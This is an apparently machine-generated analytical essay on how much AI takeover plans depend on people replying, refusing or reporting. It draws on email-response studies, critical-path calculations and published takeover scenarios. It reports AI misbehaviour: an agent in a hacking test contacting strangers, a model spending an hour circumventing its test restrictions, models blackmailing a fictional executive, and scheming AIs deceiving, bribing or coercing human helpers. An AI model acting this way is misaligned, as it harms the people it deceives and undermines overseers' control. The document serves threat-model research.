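# AI plans that depend on human cooperation: delay, refusal and reporting

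## What it means for a plan to need people, and what counts as one run

An AI agent can write a software fix in a few minutes and then wait a day for a stranger to answer the email asking them to accept it. Many of the plans that people fear from a dangerous AI contain steps like this. Somebody has to approve a code change, sign for a parcel, move money out of an account or carry equipment between buildings, and that part of the plan can't continue until they do. They may also refuse, or tell someone else what they have seen. How much this slows such a plan, and how often it stops one, depends on how quickly people answer, how many of them the plan needs, and how often they refuse or report it, all of which researchers can measure.

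An agent here is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. A run is the work of one instance of an agent, from its start until it finishes or somebody stops it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it set agents a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026. Each attempt was a separate run, even where the same model did the work.

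A helper is a person whose action the plan needs. An unwitting helper, such as a courier who has no idea why a parcel is being sent, does not know what the action is for. A gatekeeper is a person whose approval a step requires, such as a bank clerk or the maintainer who decides what goes into a shared program. Gatekeepers are usually harder to replace than helpers. If one courier does not reply, an agent can try another, but a small software project may have only one maintainer. An approach is one request to one person.

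### Why the single run matters

The best-known argument for catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, depends on several conditions. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) examined whether a model might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Such a model has to care about what happens after the current stretch of training, understand that it is in training, and judge that good behaviour now will bring power to itself or to other AIs later. Its goals then have to survive further training and still affect its behaviour in later conversations, which may share no memory with the earlier ones.

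Carlsmith has doubts about parts of this. Training keeps adjusting a model after it has begun pretending to cooperate, and he thinks its goals may well change as a result. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train a goal-directed model on long real-world tasks, and the model was somewhat more capable than humans and aware of its situation.

An argument with a weaker premise needs few of these conditions. Suppose an agent keeps one aim throughout a single long run but carries no purpose from one conversation to the next. If it settles on a harmful plan early in the run, it may still do damage before the run ends. Carlsmith allows for a similar case, in which a model that cares only about its reward in the current episode might attempt escape or takeover to get that reward, especially if the episode is quite long. But under this weaker premise,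 everything in the plan, including every reply from every person, has to happen before the run ends, unless the agent can leave its work for a later run to pick up.

Carlsmith uses "episode" for the stretch of time over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of what it does. This can differ from what engineers call an episode, such as a game of chess or one chat with a user. His example is a model in training to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. It might learn to want the most coins in those ten minutes, which is a goal within the episode, or the most coins over all time, which is a goal beyond it. The two goals could earn the same reward, because nothing that happens after the ten minutes affects the training.

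A run is a unit of use and an episode is a unit of training, so they can differ in length. A model trained on short tasks may work for days when someone gives it a long job. The reasoning about episodes still applies to runs, because an agent that cares about outcomes only up to a certain moment gains nothing from a plan whose benefits come later.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, uses the same logic as a reason for calm. He told 80,000 Hours that developers will probably do reinforcement learning (training by reward) over "a week or a month at most", so one would naturally expect a model to grab what reward it can within that time. Ambitions like taking over the world seem to him to need a much longer horizon, although he grants that deceptive habits learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. This is a good objection to a plan that needs years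 of manoeuvring. It is weaker against a plan whose slow steps are a handful of emails, since a month is long enough to get a fair number of replies.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents hold on to one aim through a long run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that kept trying where earlier ones gave up. In one evaluation, it spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its test environment. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and it trained the new model to do better. Such forgetfulness is limited reassurance, because an agent can forget its user's prohibitions as easily as its own plan. OpenAI reports that the memory training also kept the model aligned for longer.

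### Run length, computation and time horizon

For someone waiting for a reply, the length of a run is its wall-clock time, the hours between start and finish. This differs from the amount of computation, which developers often count in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An agent can wait hours for an email while using almost no tokens, and sixty agents working side by side can use a great many in very little time.

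A run can end because its budget runs out, so it matters whether the budget is set in tokens or hours. According to the security company NeuralTrust, an agent in AISI's test worked with no human in the loop until it solved the challenge or ran out of budget. If an agent has to wait for a person to reply, the wait uses hardly any of a token budget but counts in full against a limit on hours.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes time horizons, which are often cited in discussions of AI progress. A time horizon is based on how long tasks take skilled people, not how long an AI agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each agent then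 attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. METR (2026) estimated it at about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. When METR added the newer Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

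The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work, used to measure how difficult a task is. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a five-hour task in one hour. But an agent with a five-hour horizon could also spend a week waiting for a reply to an email, since waiting is not difficult. METR's tasks are self-contained, and none involves a back-and-forth with a human, whereas METR notes that most of the months-long tasks people do require collaboration. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will fare when its next step depends on somebody else.

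A software project of May 2026 shows how much the size of a job can depend on whether it is measured in human labour, calendar time or computation. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. The original had 535,496 lines. Sumner estimated that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to rewrite it, but the port took 11 days. For the main translation he ran 64 instances of Claude at once, in four groups of sixteen, which together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak.

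Those 11 days were made up of many shorter runs rather than one long one. Sumner used about 50 separate workflows, loops in which some instances wrote code and others reviewed it. Each reviewer had its own context window (the text available to a model as it works), which contained none of the writer's reasoning. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* splits the work into stages, including about two days for the first full translation and about 12 hours for some 1,600 compiler errors. An instance that had finished its file could stop there. A written porting guide, a large suite of tests and Sumner himself provided continuity between stages. He read the outputs for most of the 11 days and had Claude change the loops when something went wrong. METR similarly says of its own measure that a thousand one-hour problems do not add up to a thousand-hour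 task, because many workers could divide them up.

Firm figures for single runs are scarcer. In *UK Cyber Test*, Sarah Gooding reports that the most serious of AISI's runs, by an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5, lasted 34.5 hours. All 122 attempts took place from 25 to 28 July, so none can have lasted longer than four days. OpenAI describes in general terms models whose actions may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks", but gives no length for any particular run. Runs of a day or two therefore do happen, and OpenAI's description makes runs of some weeks plausible.

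### How an agent gets a person to act, and what can come of it

An agent that needs a person can hire one, as a business does through an online marketplace. It can persuade someone by giving reasons the person is free to weigh. It can deceive someone about who is asking or what the request is for. It can also coerce someone with threats, but that gives the person an obvious reason to call the police.

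In practice these overlap. A sender who pays a courier a real fee and lies about what is in the parcel has both hired and deceived the courier. The distinction is still useful because they fail differently. A worker who turns down a job over the fee may think no more about it, but someone who recognizes a lie has a reason to warn other people.

An approach ends in acceptance, refusal, silence or a report. A report is a warning that someone passes on, publicly or privately, and it can come from a bystander as well as from the person approached. After a refusal, the agent has its answer and can ask someone else, if there is anyone. Silence delays the agent more, since on the second day it cannot tell a busy person from an unwilling one. A report can do the most damage to a plan, because it may reach the people who run the agent or the platform it is using, and they can shut down the parts that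 were working as well as the part that failed. In AISI's 34.5-hour run, the maintainer refused, another user warned the maintainer, and several messages got no known reply.

Whether such a plan can finish within one run depends first on time. Each person adds a response time, between the request and the answer, and then the time needed to do the task. These times add up only along the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. For example, if a plan needs three replies that each take a day, the agent can have them all in one day by writing to everyone at once, but if each request depends on the previous answer, the replies take three days, about twice the length of the 34.5-hour run.

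The number of people who must agree also matters, as do the larger number the agent must ask to find them and the chance that any one of them will refuse or report. An agent short of time can write to twenty people at the same time instead of one after another, but then any of the twenty might tell somebody.

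## Which steps in published takeover stories need people

An AI on a server has no hands, so anyone who describes how it might take over the world has to explain how it gets hold of physical things. In four of the best-known accounts, people do much of this work for it, at least at the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told the oldest of the four stories in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In it, an AI that has learned to design proteins orders biological material from laboratories that do business online. Somebody then has to receive the parcel and carry out a simple preparation, after which the material begins to build more advanced machinery. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a forum post that asked readers for other routes on MIRI's behalf, repeats the story and says the AI needs "at least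 one human" whom it can pay, blackmail or fool. The laboratory staff who fill the order and the courier who delivers it are unwitting helpers, whom the AI doesn't need to win over because they are doing what seems to them routine work. The laboratory is also a gatekeeper, since it can refuse the order.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more abstract account in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the AI mostly needs people to leave it alone. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online summary of one of his chapters, researchers build an AI that gradually takes over improving itself. In the next phase, which Bostrom calls covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes from human control if it has to. It acts openly only after that. The people around it have to keep running it and believing what it tells them.

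In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that a takeover would not require an AI much cleverer than people. He supposes that human-level AIs are working together against humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first of them could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. People could find the servers and switch them off, so the AIs need premises of their own. Human allies would rent the servers and acquire the property. The AIs might recruit these allies by deception or threats, or by honestly promising to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. An ally who accepts that promise knows that the AIs plan to take over, which is unusual in these stories.

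Karnofsky adds a version in which people cautiously run very few AIs. A single AI breaks into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruits "a few human allies" and earns money, until the allies are running a huge number of AIs.

The longest story is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. A company called Galvanic has trained a model called Sable and leaves it working on maths problems overnight. The run uses 200,000 processors for sixteen hours, according to the book's figures as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a video version of the story. During the night, Sable decides that it could achieve more without its restrictions, but it doesn't persuade anyone or send anything out. It solves some of the problems in a way that will make Galvanic's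 next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants later copies to have. In the morning the engineers, pleased with the results, carry out that training. A few days later the company releases the model to its customers.

Sable asks outsiders for help only after that run, and many copies share the work. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes copies that befriend isolated people, run social media accounts through human proxies and earn money as remote freelancers. Other copies bribe researchers, and a human intermediary puts advanced robots in a remote barn.

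| Story | What people must do | How many | Do they know the purpose? | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, mail order | Fill and deliver an order, then prepare the material | At least one persuaded helper, plus laboratory staff and couriers | Staff and couriers do not; the persuaded helper may know part of it | About a week |
| Bostrom, covert preparation, as in *Superintelligence 8* | Keep running the AI and trusting it | No figure | No | No figure |
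| Karnofsky, many AIs | Rent servers, acquire property, help to make robots | No figure | Some allies do | No figure |
| Karnofsky, few AIs | Rent servers and run more AIs | "A few" at first | Unclear | No figure |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as in SuperSummary | Train and release the model, act as proxies, give access to laboratories, house robots | No figure, but many | Mostly not | About five months of gathering resources before rival AIs become its main concern; three years to superintelligence |

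Only the first story has both a headcount and a deadline, and nobody in any of them has a stated chance of saying no.

### Slow, unreliable and suspicious people

Sceptics think that published takeover stories pass too quickly over the steps that need people. A person who gets an odd request by email may not open it for days, may do the job badly, or may show the email to a colleague and ask what it is about. Leaders who attracted large followings relied a good deal on their presence and reputation. An AI that communicates by text or video would have to depend more on money and threats, and governments can freeze money. It could use a human front man, but then the plan would depend on him.

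The sceptics also point out that people take a long time to build complicated things, even when everyone involved is willing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale. If an AI hired a few strangers online and gave them instructions for a machine that nobody had built before, they would presumably be no faster.

Some replies to *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* were similarly sceptical. One reader said that a request with no stated assumptions about technology or motives was an invitation to write "horror sci-fi short stories". Another reader had suggested that an AI could gain resources legally by running a very successful company. Someone objected that an AI in that position might have only a chief executive's freedom, so it could negotiate a merger but could not hire scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas.

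That objection helps to show that the sceptics' case is strongest when a plan needs people to do something outside their normal job. People do routine work without asking many questions, but become difficult when asked for something else. Suspicion is much more likely to stop a plan that needs a researcher to let a stranger into a laboratory than one that needs a courier to deliver a parcel.

The mail-order story is the most exposed to delay. Yudkowsky thought the sequence might take about a week from the moment the AI could design the proteins. According to *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, some laboratories boasted of filling orders in 72 hours. That would leave about four days for delivery, finding the helper and the helper's work, and a helper who was away for the weekend could use up most of that time. Yudkowsky remarks that an AI thinking a million times faster than a person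 would experience the week as about 19,500 years, and might use the time to find a better plan. But thinking faster would not shorten the wait for the helper.

However, delays would disrupt the timetable more than the plan, because the AI needs only one person to accept and can ask others. Yudkowsky's story offers a week as an imaginable timescale and sets no deadline, but the AI would face one if it had to finish within a single run. A week is nearly five times as long as AISI's 34.5-hour run.

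A greater difficulty is that the preparation has to work the first time. New technology usually fails in its early trials. Each failure would require another order, another delivery and another request to a helper who has seen the previous attempt fail, so Yudkowsky's single human step could easily become ten.

Delay matters much less to Bostrom's AI, because covert preparation has no deadline. Suspicion could stop it, but Bostrom deals with this largely by assumption. He credits such an AI with "superpowers", which include manipulating people's psychology. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an ability is a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that persuasive could overcome nearly any refusal. The sceptics can fairly reply that this assumes the AI has social skills without explaining why it would. Humans learn these skills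 through years of dealing with one another, and plenty of clever people never become good at them.

*A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, argues that writers on AI risk have concentrated on fast takeovers and overlooked how patient a system that does not age can be. Such an AI could act with restraint and in secret. Waiting works well against human delay, but it also gives suspicious people decades to notice something. It also requires the AI to keep the same aim through a great many runs, a demanding premise that the single-run argument tries to avoid.

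Refusals would hardly hinder the AIs in Karnofsky's main story, since there are hundreds of millions of them and each can try somebody else. But the more people they ask, the more likely someone is to report them. Allies who know the plan's purpose are a particular risk, because the plan has no end date and they can change their minds at any time. Karnofsky grants that there would probably be warning signs, but replies that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people can go quickly from not fighting to fighting when they see a chance of success. This explains why an uprising might grow faster than the response to it. It applies less to the earlier stage, when a small number of allies are renting servers and any one of them could reveal the plan.

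Karnofsky also argues that, even after discovery, governments might hesitate to attack an AI headquarters with enough weapons and human allies, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries. If so, a report would have to come early to be of much use. He and the sceptics therefore disagree mainly about how far the AIs could get before the first serious warning, and he gives no figures for estimating this.

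Yudkowsky and Soares allow more time for people than Yudkowsky did in 2008, but they also give their AI, Sable, a lot of luck. According to SuperSummary, the pandemic in the middle of the plot depends on a researcher who says he was trying to cure diseases, a distracted security monitor and some neighbours who play bagpipes on a dare. Nearly everybody's mistakes help the AI, which gives readers a reason to be sceptical. But the steps that set Sable free are quite believable. Engineers train a model that has done well and customers install a product they have paid for, without Sable having to persuade any of them.

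The two authors do not think much depends on these details. They explain on the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story might then have gone straight from the opening of chapter 7 to the superintelligence of chapter 9, skipping almost all the human proxies, bribed researchers and barns. They add in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that if the world secured the internet and its DNA laboratories, a superintelligence would find another channel.

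The authors can give up any one human step and keep the ending, so their conclusion is very hard to attack through a single step. The story is also poor evidence about how people would behave, since the authors chose those scenes partly to make the plot easy to follow. This reply works best for an AI that has many channels open to it and can see all of them. An agent with more ordinary abilities that needs one particular maintainer to accept one particular change before its run ends may have no other channel.

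### Replacing the people

Another answer to the sceptics is that the plan may stop needing people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, writing for the research group Forethought, make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider a person or small group using AI to seize power, rather than an AI acting for itself. Nobody has ever been able to seize or hold a country alone, because enough soldiers have to agree to occupy buildings and enough officials have to agree to keep the government working. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within three days. If AI workers could do the officials' jobs and military robots could do the soldiers', the plotters would need to persuade far fewer people, and a refusal of that kind could no longer stop them.

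The argument also applies to a misaligned AI, except that the AI may lack the legal authority, staff and money that let a president or the head of a large company order robots and put them to work. An agent that starts with only an email account would first have to get people with authority to bring in the robots, or wait for them to do so for their own reasons.

By default, Karnofsky expects people to use AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, putting the AIs in direct contact with large numbers of robots and weapons and perhaps in control of them. People still cooperate in that world, but they do so earlier and openly, when businesses and armies buy the systems. Sable similarly promotes robotics research while it still depends on human workers. According to SuperSummary, labor shortages after the pandemic end all resistance to automation, and factories begin making humanoid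 robots to replace the dead.

Replacement can also involve only a few people. In the book, Sable needs Galvanic's engineers to carry out the training that spreads its thoughts to later copies. In the video version, according to AI in Context, the model adjusts its own weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves). The makers changed this partly for simplicity and partly to bring the story closer to current systems. The change removes several people the plan depended on, along with the wait for them to come in to work.

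The sceptics' examples help to show the argument's limits. People still have to build the robots and the factories that make them. A chip plant costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and during construction the plan needs more human labour than before. Many gatekeepers are also needed because of a rule rather than a skill. Software might check a loan application as well as a bank officer does, but the officer's approval is still required until the bank changes its rule. The AI replacements might also refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to make rules against their models helping with coups, which would give AI workers some of the role that reluctant soldiers have had.

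### What software can do alone in 2026

The desk work in these stories no longer needs many people. Sumner's 11-day port of Bun shows how much programming one person can now supervise, and in AISI's test an agent wrote to strangers without human help.

Software could do some of the jobs that Karnofsky gives to human allies. He points out in his notes that a customer generally does not have to appear in person to rent time on a company's servers, and that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency.

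Software can easily produce a signature, but a contract needs a party whom the other side can hold to it. The law does not treat an AI model as a person, so when software signs, it normally does so on behalf of somebody else. The same difficulty arises with bank accounts, since banks have to establish who their customers are, and with the title to land. An agent that can already use its operator's accounts can do a lot without its own identity, but only within what those accounts allow, and the operator can see what it spends. Buying the property in Karnofsky's story would require a person or a company as the owner, and a company needs people who are accountable for it.

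One reader of *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* proposed a route with no human helpers. The AI breaks into one computer after another, using what it finds on each to reach the next, until it controls enough of them to operate factory robots. Another reply in the thread explains the problem with the last step. The Stuxnet malware reportedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but whoever controlled it could not have used it to run the Iranian nuclear programme for their own ends. Breaking a machine remotely is much easier than getting a factory to make something new. A plan that has to produce something physical will therefore usually need people on site, though one that aims only at damage may need no one's help.

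Robots do a lot of repetitive work in factories and warehouses, where people have arranged the building around them. They are much less useful for the odd jobs in these stories, such as signing for a parcel, preparing its contents or getting equipment into a barn. An agent can now advertise such a job on an online marketplace without first building a relationship with anyone, but a person still has to see the advertisement, accept the job and travel to the site.

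## How long people take to answer and act

People answer email quickly when they already know the sender. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied two million Yahoo Mail users and 16 billion messages in their mailboxes from a period of several months. It measured reply times for 1.3 million pairs of users who had each sent the other at least five replies. Half of the replies arrived within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. The most common reply time was two minutes.

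The average reply time, however, was 1,157 minutes, or just over 19 hours. This is about 25 times the median because a few replies took very long. An hour would be enough for most replies, but an agent that planned on it would occasionally still be waiting weeks later.

People were slower to answer messages that arrived at night or at the weekend. The median reply took 28 minutes from a phone and 62 minutes from a desktop computer. The best single predictor of how fast someone would reply was their usual reply time in the past, which a stranger has no way of knowing.

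On days when people received little email, they replied to about a quarter of it, but on days when they received around 100 messages, they replied to fewer than 5%. The replies they did send on busy days came faster. Overloaded people seem to deal with what is at the top of the inbox and ignore the rest, so a sender is more likely to get no reply from them than a late one.

These are favourable figures for anyone waiting. The pairs already corresponded, and a reply time exists only for a message that somebody answered.

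### Requests from strangers

Field experiments on discrimination provide better evidence about strangers. In *What Happens Before?* (Milkman, Akinola and Chugh, 2015), 6,548 professors at 259 American universities each received one email from a fictional prospective doctoral student. The student asked for ten minutes of the professor's time, either that day or the following Monday. All the emails went out at 8 a.m. local time.

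Within a week, 67% of the professors had replied. Of those replies, 95% came in the first 48 hours and only 0.4% on the seventh day. So about 64 of every 100 professors answered within two days, and about three of the other 36 answered in the next five. Someone who has heard nothing after two days therefore has less than a one in ten chance of getting a reply that week. An agent could reasonably treat two days of silence as a no, but by then it would have waited longer than AISI's entire 34.5-hour run.

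Professors are probably easier to get help from than most people, because talking to prospective students is part of their job and the request was small. Nearly all who replied were willing to help in some way, but many could not meet on the date the student had asked for, so even a friendly reply within the hour might lead to a meeting a week or two later.

Public officials leave many messages unanswered. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) combined 41 experiments in which researchers wrote to officials, mostly in the United States, as members of the public. On average, 53% of the messages got a reply, ranging from 19% to 79%. In the 19 experiments that also judged the quality of the answers, about 45% of messages got a good one.

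The researchers waited a median of 35 days, and at most about ten months, before they stopped counting replies. Costa found no significant difference in reply rates between the experiments that waited longer and those that stopped sooner. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this comparison could miss a modest number of late replies, but the result matches what happened among the professors. Most strangers who answer an email do so in the first few days.

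### The dispute over very slow replies

The simplest way to model waiting is to assume that a person is equally likely to reply in any given hour, however long the message has already been there. Reply times then follow an exponential distribution, in which very long waits are rare. In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005), the physicist Albert-László Barabási examined the email records of several thousand users and found far more long waits than this model predicts. For the user whose replies he plotted, a wait of ten hours was about a tenth as likely as a wait of one hour. Under an exponential distribution, the likelihood would eventually fall much faster.

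He explained this with a model of a to-do list, in which a person always does the most important task and a new task of random importance replaces it. Important tasks get done almost at once. An unimportant task waits until everything ranked above it is done, and many of the new tasks that arrive in the meantime also rank above it. In his simulations, a list of two tasks was enough to produce a few extremely long waits. When the person picked tasks at random instead, the waiting times followed an exponential distribution.

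Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral (2005), in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, reanalyzed the email records Barabási had used, which covered 3,188 people on a university server over 83 days. They pointed out that the user in Barabási's plot appeared to reply most often in under five seconds, too little time to read a message. They also found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, fitted the data far better than Barabási's distribution did.

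Barabási, Goh and Vazquez, in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails"*, accepted that a log-normal curve might fit some users equally well, but thought the records were too short to tell. They also objected that their critics had not explained why people would produce such a curve. A longer analysis, *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, described reply times as a mixture of two log-normal distributions and rejected the to-do list model altogether. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, then offered an explanation based on Poisson processes, the kind of random timing that Barabási had argued against.

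Who was right matters little for estimating how long a plan takes, because both sides found many quick replies and a few extremely slow ones. They disagreed about the shape of the distribution and its cause. Barabási and his colleagues also pointed out that recorded waits include the time before the recipient sees the message. If an email arrives at nine and the recipient first opens her inbox just before noon, she may answer within a minute of seeing it, but the records will show a wait of about three hours, which is also how long the sender waits.

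### Offices, parcels and banks

Institutions add delays of their own. An office that opens from nine to five on weekdays is open for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A request that arrives at a random moment waits an average of about 15 hours for the office to be open, and one that arrives at five on a Friday waits 64 hours. A 34.5-hour run that began at a random moment would have about an 18% chance of falling entirely within the weekend closure, when nobody could approve anything.

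Delivery takes longer and is harder to hurry, as in Yudkowsky's mail-order story. The time an identity check takes varies more. Software may accept a document within minutes, but if it doesn't, the applicant has to wait for a staff member to review the case during office hours.

Under rules in force since October 2024, a bank in the United Kingdom may hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. If a customer orders a payment on a Friday, the bank might not release the money until the following Thursday.

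Asking more people does little to shorten these delays, unlike the wait for a slow reply, because fifty clerks at one bank all go home at the same time. But rules can also make institutions quicker to deal with. Costa left out a Swedish experiment because Swedish law requires officials to answer the public, and almost all of them did.

### The Arup transfers

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, the British engineering firm, made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to fraudsters posing as his colleagues. The fraud began with a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction that had to be carried out. According to the South China Morning Post, the employee then joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other staff, and was told to pay the money into five bank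 accounts over a week.

People ran this fraud, using AI for the impersonation. According to Tech Monitor, senior police superintendent Baron Chan told reporters he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. The case is still relevant to AI agents because it gives some idea of how quickly an employee will act on a request he believes is genuine.

The employee acted fast, making fifteen transfers in a week, an average of three every working day. Moving money was ordinary work for someone in a finance department, but the secrecy was not, and according to Fortune (2024) he had suspicions at first and put them aside. Chan said this was because the people on the call looked like the real ones. Once the employee believed that his superiors wanted the payments made, each transfer was another task from people whose instructions he normally followed.

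The fraud took longer to discover. The employee realized what had happened after he checked with head office in Britain, which he could have done on the first day. Fortune reports that the company started looking into it a week after the first contact. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), the police received a report on 29 January, by which time all 15 transfers had gone through. The South China Morning Post dates the first message to mid-January, so the gap between that message and the police report may have been closer to two weeks.

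Only the longer runs that OpenAI describes would be long enough to cover a week. But the transfers averaged about US$1.7 million each, so a plan that needed only that much money would have ended after the first transfer.

The Arup fraud is a single case, and it became famous because it worked. Newspapers rarely report fraudulent messages that employees delete. The case is good evidence that an employee can act quickly on a large request, but it is little help in estimating how often employees do.

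### The critical path

Only the delays on the critical path make a plan take longer. Suppose an agent wants equipment installed at a site. The supplier takes 4 hours to confirm the order and 48 to deliver. Meanwhile, the agent writes to a technician, who answers after 12 hours. Once the equipment arrives, the technician needs 3 hours to install it.

These times add up to 67 hours, but the plan takes only 55. The critical path runs through the supplier, the delivery and the installation. The technician's reply isn't on it, since he could take up to 52 hours to answer without delaying the plan. If he answered in five minutes, the plan would still take 55 hours, but if the delivery came a day late, it would take 79.

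The critical path can also change during a run. If the technician goes away for four days before he answers, his reply takes 96 hours and the plan takes 99, while the equipment sits in its box for nearly two days. A step that needs several people has to wait for the slowest, so a plan can be late even if most people answer promptly.

### Waiting for five people

Suppose a plan needs five people to agree, all of them eventually will, and each takes an average of 24 hours to answer. If the agent asks them one after another, getting all five answers takes an average of 120 hours.

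If the AI asks all five people at once, the total wait is easiest to calculate by assuming exponential response times. If each person takes 24 hours on average, the first of the five answers comes after an average of 24/5 = 4.8 hours. Under the exponential assumption, the time the other four have already spent doesn't affect how much longer they will take, so the second answer comes after another 24/4 = 6 hours on average. The third takes a further 8 hours, the fourth 12 and the last 24. The average total is 24 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 54.8 hours, and the wait for the last person accounts for nearly half of it.

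In general, to find the average wait for a given number of answers, divide the average response time by the number of people who have yet to answer, do this again after each answer with one person fewer, and add up the results. With *n* people asked, *k* answers needed and an average response time of *m*, the wait is:

*m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

If the agent asks fifty people and needs only the first five answers, the wait is 24 × (1/50 + 1/49 + 1/48 + 1/47 + 1/46) = 2.5 hours, because the agent doesn't wait for the 45 slowest people. This works only if any five answers will do, and asking so many people also affects the chance that somebody reports the request.

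Real response times have a longer tail than an exponential curve. A log-normal curve with the median and average that Kooti and colleagues measured would put about 91% of replies within a day, which agrees well with the "more than 90%" they reported. An exponential curve with the same average would put only 71% within a day. The table compares the two kinds of curve, with the log-normal one stretched slightly so that both average 24 hours. The log-normal figures are approximate.

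| | Exponential: average | Exponential: half finish within | Long tail: average | Long tail: half finish within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, one after another | 120 hours | 112 hours | 120 hours | About a day |
| Five people, all at once | 54.8 hours | 49 hours | About 107 hours | About 17 hours |
| First five answers from fifty people | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours | A few minutes | A few minutes |

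If response times have a long tail, the average for five people asked in turn is still 120 hours, because the average total is the sum of the individual averages whatever the distribution. But half of such plans would now finish in about a day, since most people answer quickly and a few very slow ones account for most of the average. Asking everyone at once reduces the average only to 107 hours, because most of the delay comes from a single very slow person, who takes just as long either way.

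An agent with a deadline should therefore care more about the chance that one person will be very slow than about the average time. If it needs particular people, a long tail makes the finishing time less predictable. The plan will probably finish sooner than the exponential formula suggests, but it could take weeks. The long tail hardly matters if any five out of fifty people will do, because the agent never waits for the slow ones. The few minutes in the last row are unrealistically short, since people need time to read and consider a stranger's request.

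All these figures assume that everyone answers eventually. If a third of people never do, as with the professors, the chance of getting five answers from five people is only about 13%, even before counting refusals. The agent could then wait forever, so the average wait has no meaning. Missing answers matter much less if the agent asks fifty people. About 33 would answer, and if response times are exponentially distributed, the first five answers would take 3.9 hours instead of 2.5.

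The formula also assumes that people respond independently. But people in one country sleep at roughly the same hours and take the same public holidays, so fifty of them might all be silent until morning.

### Tests with simulated people

Many tests of dangerous AI behaviour leave out the time people take to respond. In the blackmail simulations that Anthropic published in 2025, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose him. The executive existed only as text, whereas a real one might be in a meeting, leave the message until Monday or ring the company's lawyers. These tests can measure how often a model makes a threat, but not how long a person would take to respond. Researchers could add a delay to the simulation, but the result would depend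 on the delay they chose.

Experiments with real recipients can measure how long people take to answer. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote the others. Reply rates differed by just 2% overall, so legislators were nearly as willing to answer the software as the students. Kreps and Kriner compared how often the legislators replied, not how soon, but reply times could be worked out from the time stamps on the replies.

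## Hiring people through online marketplaces

An agent that hires through an online marketplace waits less than one that emails strangers, because the workers registered there have already said they want work. The marketplace also gives the agent a standard way to describe a job, set a price and pay.

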